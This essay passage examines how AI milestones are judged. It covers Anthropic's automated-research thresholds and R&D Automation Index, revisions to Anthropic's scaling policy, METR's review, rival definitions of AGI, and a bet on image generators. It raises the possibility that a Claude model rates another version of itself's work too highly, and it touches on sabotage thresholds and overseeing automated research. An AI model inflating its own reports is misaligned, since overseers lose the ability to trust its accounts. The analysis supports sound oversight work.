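Nobody can observe the first column, just as nobody could observe deaths under a policy the government never adopted. Two people who agree about the actual pace can therefore reach different verdicts if one puts the expected pace at 1.0 and the other at 1.2.

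In July, Anthropic clarified the case in the last row, where AI doubles the pace of research but only offsets a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace steady. Anthropic doesn't count this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may just continue. Excluding it fits that purpose, but someone worried about how much research people still do themselves would want to count it.

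### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure, the share of its own AI research and development that Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which counts as "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

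Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. A model might rate work by another version of itself too highly, though February's low figure is some evidence against a large, constant bias. If the raters had always moved a tenth of all lower-level work up to AL4, February's figure would have been around 10%.

But a bias could have grown as the amount of borderline work increased. Most of the work in August was at AL3, where "close direction" can be hard to tell from "supervision". If the raters scored one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 19%. Anthropic could check for this bias by asking employees to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

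A share of work also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or in hours. If Claude led 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 took an hour each while the other 74 took ten hours each, it would have led about 3% of the working time.

Even a perfect index would not show whether research had become twice as fast. Suppose Claude leads work that accounts for 26% of working time and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. Research would then take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher if Claude also speeds up the work it shares with people, or lower if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

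In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several measures, including how much of the research budget goes to capital. They also want to know whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the work.

### Changing the criteria while they apply

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026 and had updated it four times by July. The table compares the thresholds in the February version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), with the July wording.

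| Part of the threshold | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons: the model's ability | It can "significantly help threat actors" | It can substitute for scarce specialists |
| New weapons: the possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Automated research | It could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | It could replace all the researchers, or progress doubles under the conditions described above |

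Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the system card for Mythos 5. The threshold is now harder to cross in one way, because a model has to do more, and easier in another, because the weapon can do less damage. Under February's wording, significant help might have been enough if it extended to weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. The revision could therefore have changed the verdict on Mythos 5, but readers can't tell whether it did. Anthropic said it made the revision to describe the threat more accurately, and there is no evidence that it changed the wording to clear the model.

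The case for revising criteria is that nobody can write good ones for systems that don't exist yet. Anthropic's criterion of "two years of progress in one" could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic clarified it in April after readers noticed the ambiguity. In 2024, it had already stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because its most accurate tests changed so often. A company that kept a bad test could miss a danger or waste effort on a harmless model.

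Version 3.0 also changed Anthropic's commitments. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of AI development.

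The case against changing a threshold is that a commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, which is also when a company has the most reason to revise it. If Anthropic can change a threshold as its models approach it, the threshold no longer limits what the company does. For example, version 3.0 dropped the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work only two weeks after Anthropic called it increasingly difficult to rule out. Version 3.0 kept a related threshold for sabotage and promised regular reports on the risk, so Anthropic still has a duty to explain the risk.

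*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors didn't make similar commitments. This fairly answers anyone who thought the old policy was unbreakable, but it also means that outsiders should never have treated the policy as a binding test. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

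Anthropic publishes every version of its thresholds with a list of changes, so readers can compare the wording, but they lack the evidence to apply the old wording themselves. If a threshold changes while Anthropic is testing a model, it could report whether the model crosses the threshold under each version, as a forecaster should do with her results when she revises a registered criterion.

### What outsiders can check

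Outside evaluators can check some parts of these verdicts much more easily than others.

| Claim | What an outsider could check | What would still take judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Astra found unknown flaws | The software's makers can confirm the flaws that OpenAI reports to them | Whether it can do this in "many" systems |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research | An evaluator with access to the records can rate a sample again | Where AL3 ends and AL4 begins |
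| AI progress has not doubled | Anyone can compare the scores of successive models | How fast progress would have been without AI |
| Anthropic followed its own policy | A reviewer can check about once a year whether it took the required steps | Whether its conclusions about risk were right |

Judging whether an AI system has crossed a threshold mostly depends on access that companies give voluntarily. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the supply of such evidence as patchy in *When AI Builds AI*.

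Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the policy doesn't require an outside review of its decision that a model hasn't. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything.

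METR reviewed the February risk report without waiting for those conditions. METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the answers provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

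METR's criticism doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, since a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. But if the company has to show that its model is safe, a weak argument is enough to fail. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took into account changes that Anthropic planned to make and repeated the main criticisms. It covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic already had the more capable Mythos Preview. With METR's October assessment, the obstacle for readers was instead that Anthropic had removed evidence.

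Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that they would get access comparable to that of employees. They could then rate a sample of tasks for the index themselves. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators wherever the records stay secret, but the evaluators don't sell the model.

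### Who decides that a machine is generally intelligent

People disagree even more about artificial general intelligence (AGI), because they disagree about what the term means. Metaculus tries to avoid the problem by using lists of tests in its questions about the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, instead asks when most members of its panel will agree that AGI exists. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had built AGI.

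| Judge | What counts |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system passes a Turing test, answers questions about ambiguous pronouns, does well on a school mathematics exam and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| Metaculus, "general" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assembles a model car, answers questions in many academic subjects and solves programming problems |
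| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical job |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI declares AGI, and the expert panel confirms it |

A system that could do any office job but couldn't control a robot would meet the institute's definition without meeting the criteria of the second Metaculus question. A system could also pass all the tests on the first Metaculus list and still do accounting poorly.

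Lists of tests also leave some discretion. The first Metaculus question allows fewer than ten copies of the mathematics exam in the system's training data. Most leading models were trained on huge amounts of internet text, so a strict judge would reject nearly all of them, however good they were at mathematics. The question also describes its Turing test by reference to the Loebner Prize, which is no longer held.

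A majority vote avoids relying on outdated tests, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion. The choice of members can also decide the result. Suppose 40% of experts would say that a system is AGI. A panel of five chosen at random would vote yes 32% of the time, while a panel of 101 would do so only about 2% of the time. OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement tied some payments and rights to the panel's verdict, so both companies had a financial interest in who sat on it. Their announcement neither named the members nor defined AGI.

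ARC Prize has refused to call Astra AGI, even though the model completed nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games on one of the two harnesses. The refusal fits a standard that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet set out in 2024. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, no single benchmark can prove that a system is AGI, because one new set of puzzles could still show that it isn't. The burden of proof is on anyone who claims AGI, and the verdict depends partly on how hard people look for such puzzles.

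### A bet on image generators

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would soon be able to draw complicated scenes. Image generators could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, they tended to put it on the astronaut. Vitor thought fixing this would require something close to human-level understanding.

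Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Scott Alexander's bet on AI image generation. On 1 June 2025, the two bettors would give the best available model five descriptions, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. The model would draw ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three descriptions, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". If the bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

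In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory, reporting that Google's Imagen had drawn the cat in a top hat, the llama, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had asked for robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He was stricter about the number of attempts, counting a third scene as a miss because another Google model got it right only in its eleventh image.

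Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to label data, asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, but they split five to five over the llama because the supposed bell looked more like a globe. None saw a farmer. Even if the llama had counted, Imagen would have had only two scenes out of five. Surge had also asked workers to guess the descriptions from the pictures alone, and nobody guessed that the llama had a bell on its tail. This is good evidence that Alexander saw the bell partly because he was looking for it. He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

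The judge's strictness also surprised forecasters. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would satisfy the judge, Edwin Chen, who ran Surge. The community gave this a 90% chance. In January 2024, Chen's team accepted only two scenes from OpenAI's DALL-E 3, so the question resolved "No" and a 90% forecast got a Brier score of 0.81. Forecasters had some warning, because Surge's workers had already rejected loose matches in 2022.

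By December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four correct scenes out of five from a newer Google model, using only four images for each scene. Alexander scored similar results three out of five. On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's 4o model got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he had to count one ball as red on the grounds that the whole picture had a yellow tint.

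It helped that the terms fixed the descriptions, the number of images and the date in advance, and named someone to settle disputes. The long deadline also helped, because by then the best model was so good that hardly anyone could dispute the result. If the bet had ended in December 2024, the winner might have depended on whether a raven picture looked enough like stained glass.

The terms also didn't cover early victories, and read literally they allowed only a test on 1 June 2025. The standard "correct in every particular" didn't specify how much a robot had to look like a farmer. The description "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" was ambiguous too, because either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat.

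A model could also win the bet by succeeding only occasionally. Suppose it draws each scene correctly in one image out of ten on average, and the images are independent. With ten images for each scene, it would have a 65% chance of getting at least one right for a given scene, and a 77% chance of winning the bet. With a single image for each scene, its chance of winning would be less than 1%. Alexander later thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

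Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of claims about AI, accepted that Alexander had won the bet. But in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he denied that the result meant AI could now reliably combine the parts of a scene. Alexander found that 4o failed on a harder description, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He thinks the model has a limited working memory, as people do, but admits he can't prove it. The five descriptions had also been public for three years, so a developer could have trained a model on them, though nobody has shown that one did. A better test of the wider claim would use descriptions written after the model's release and count how many images were right.
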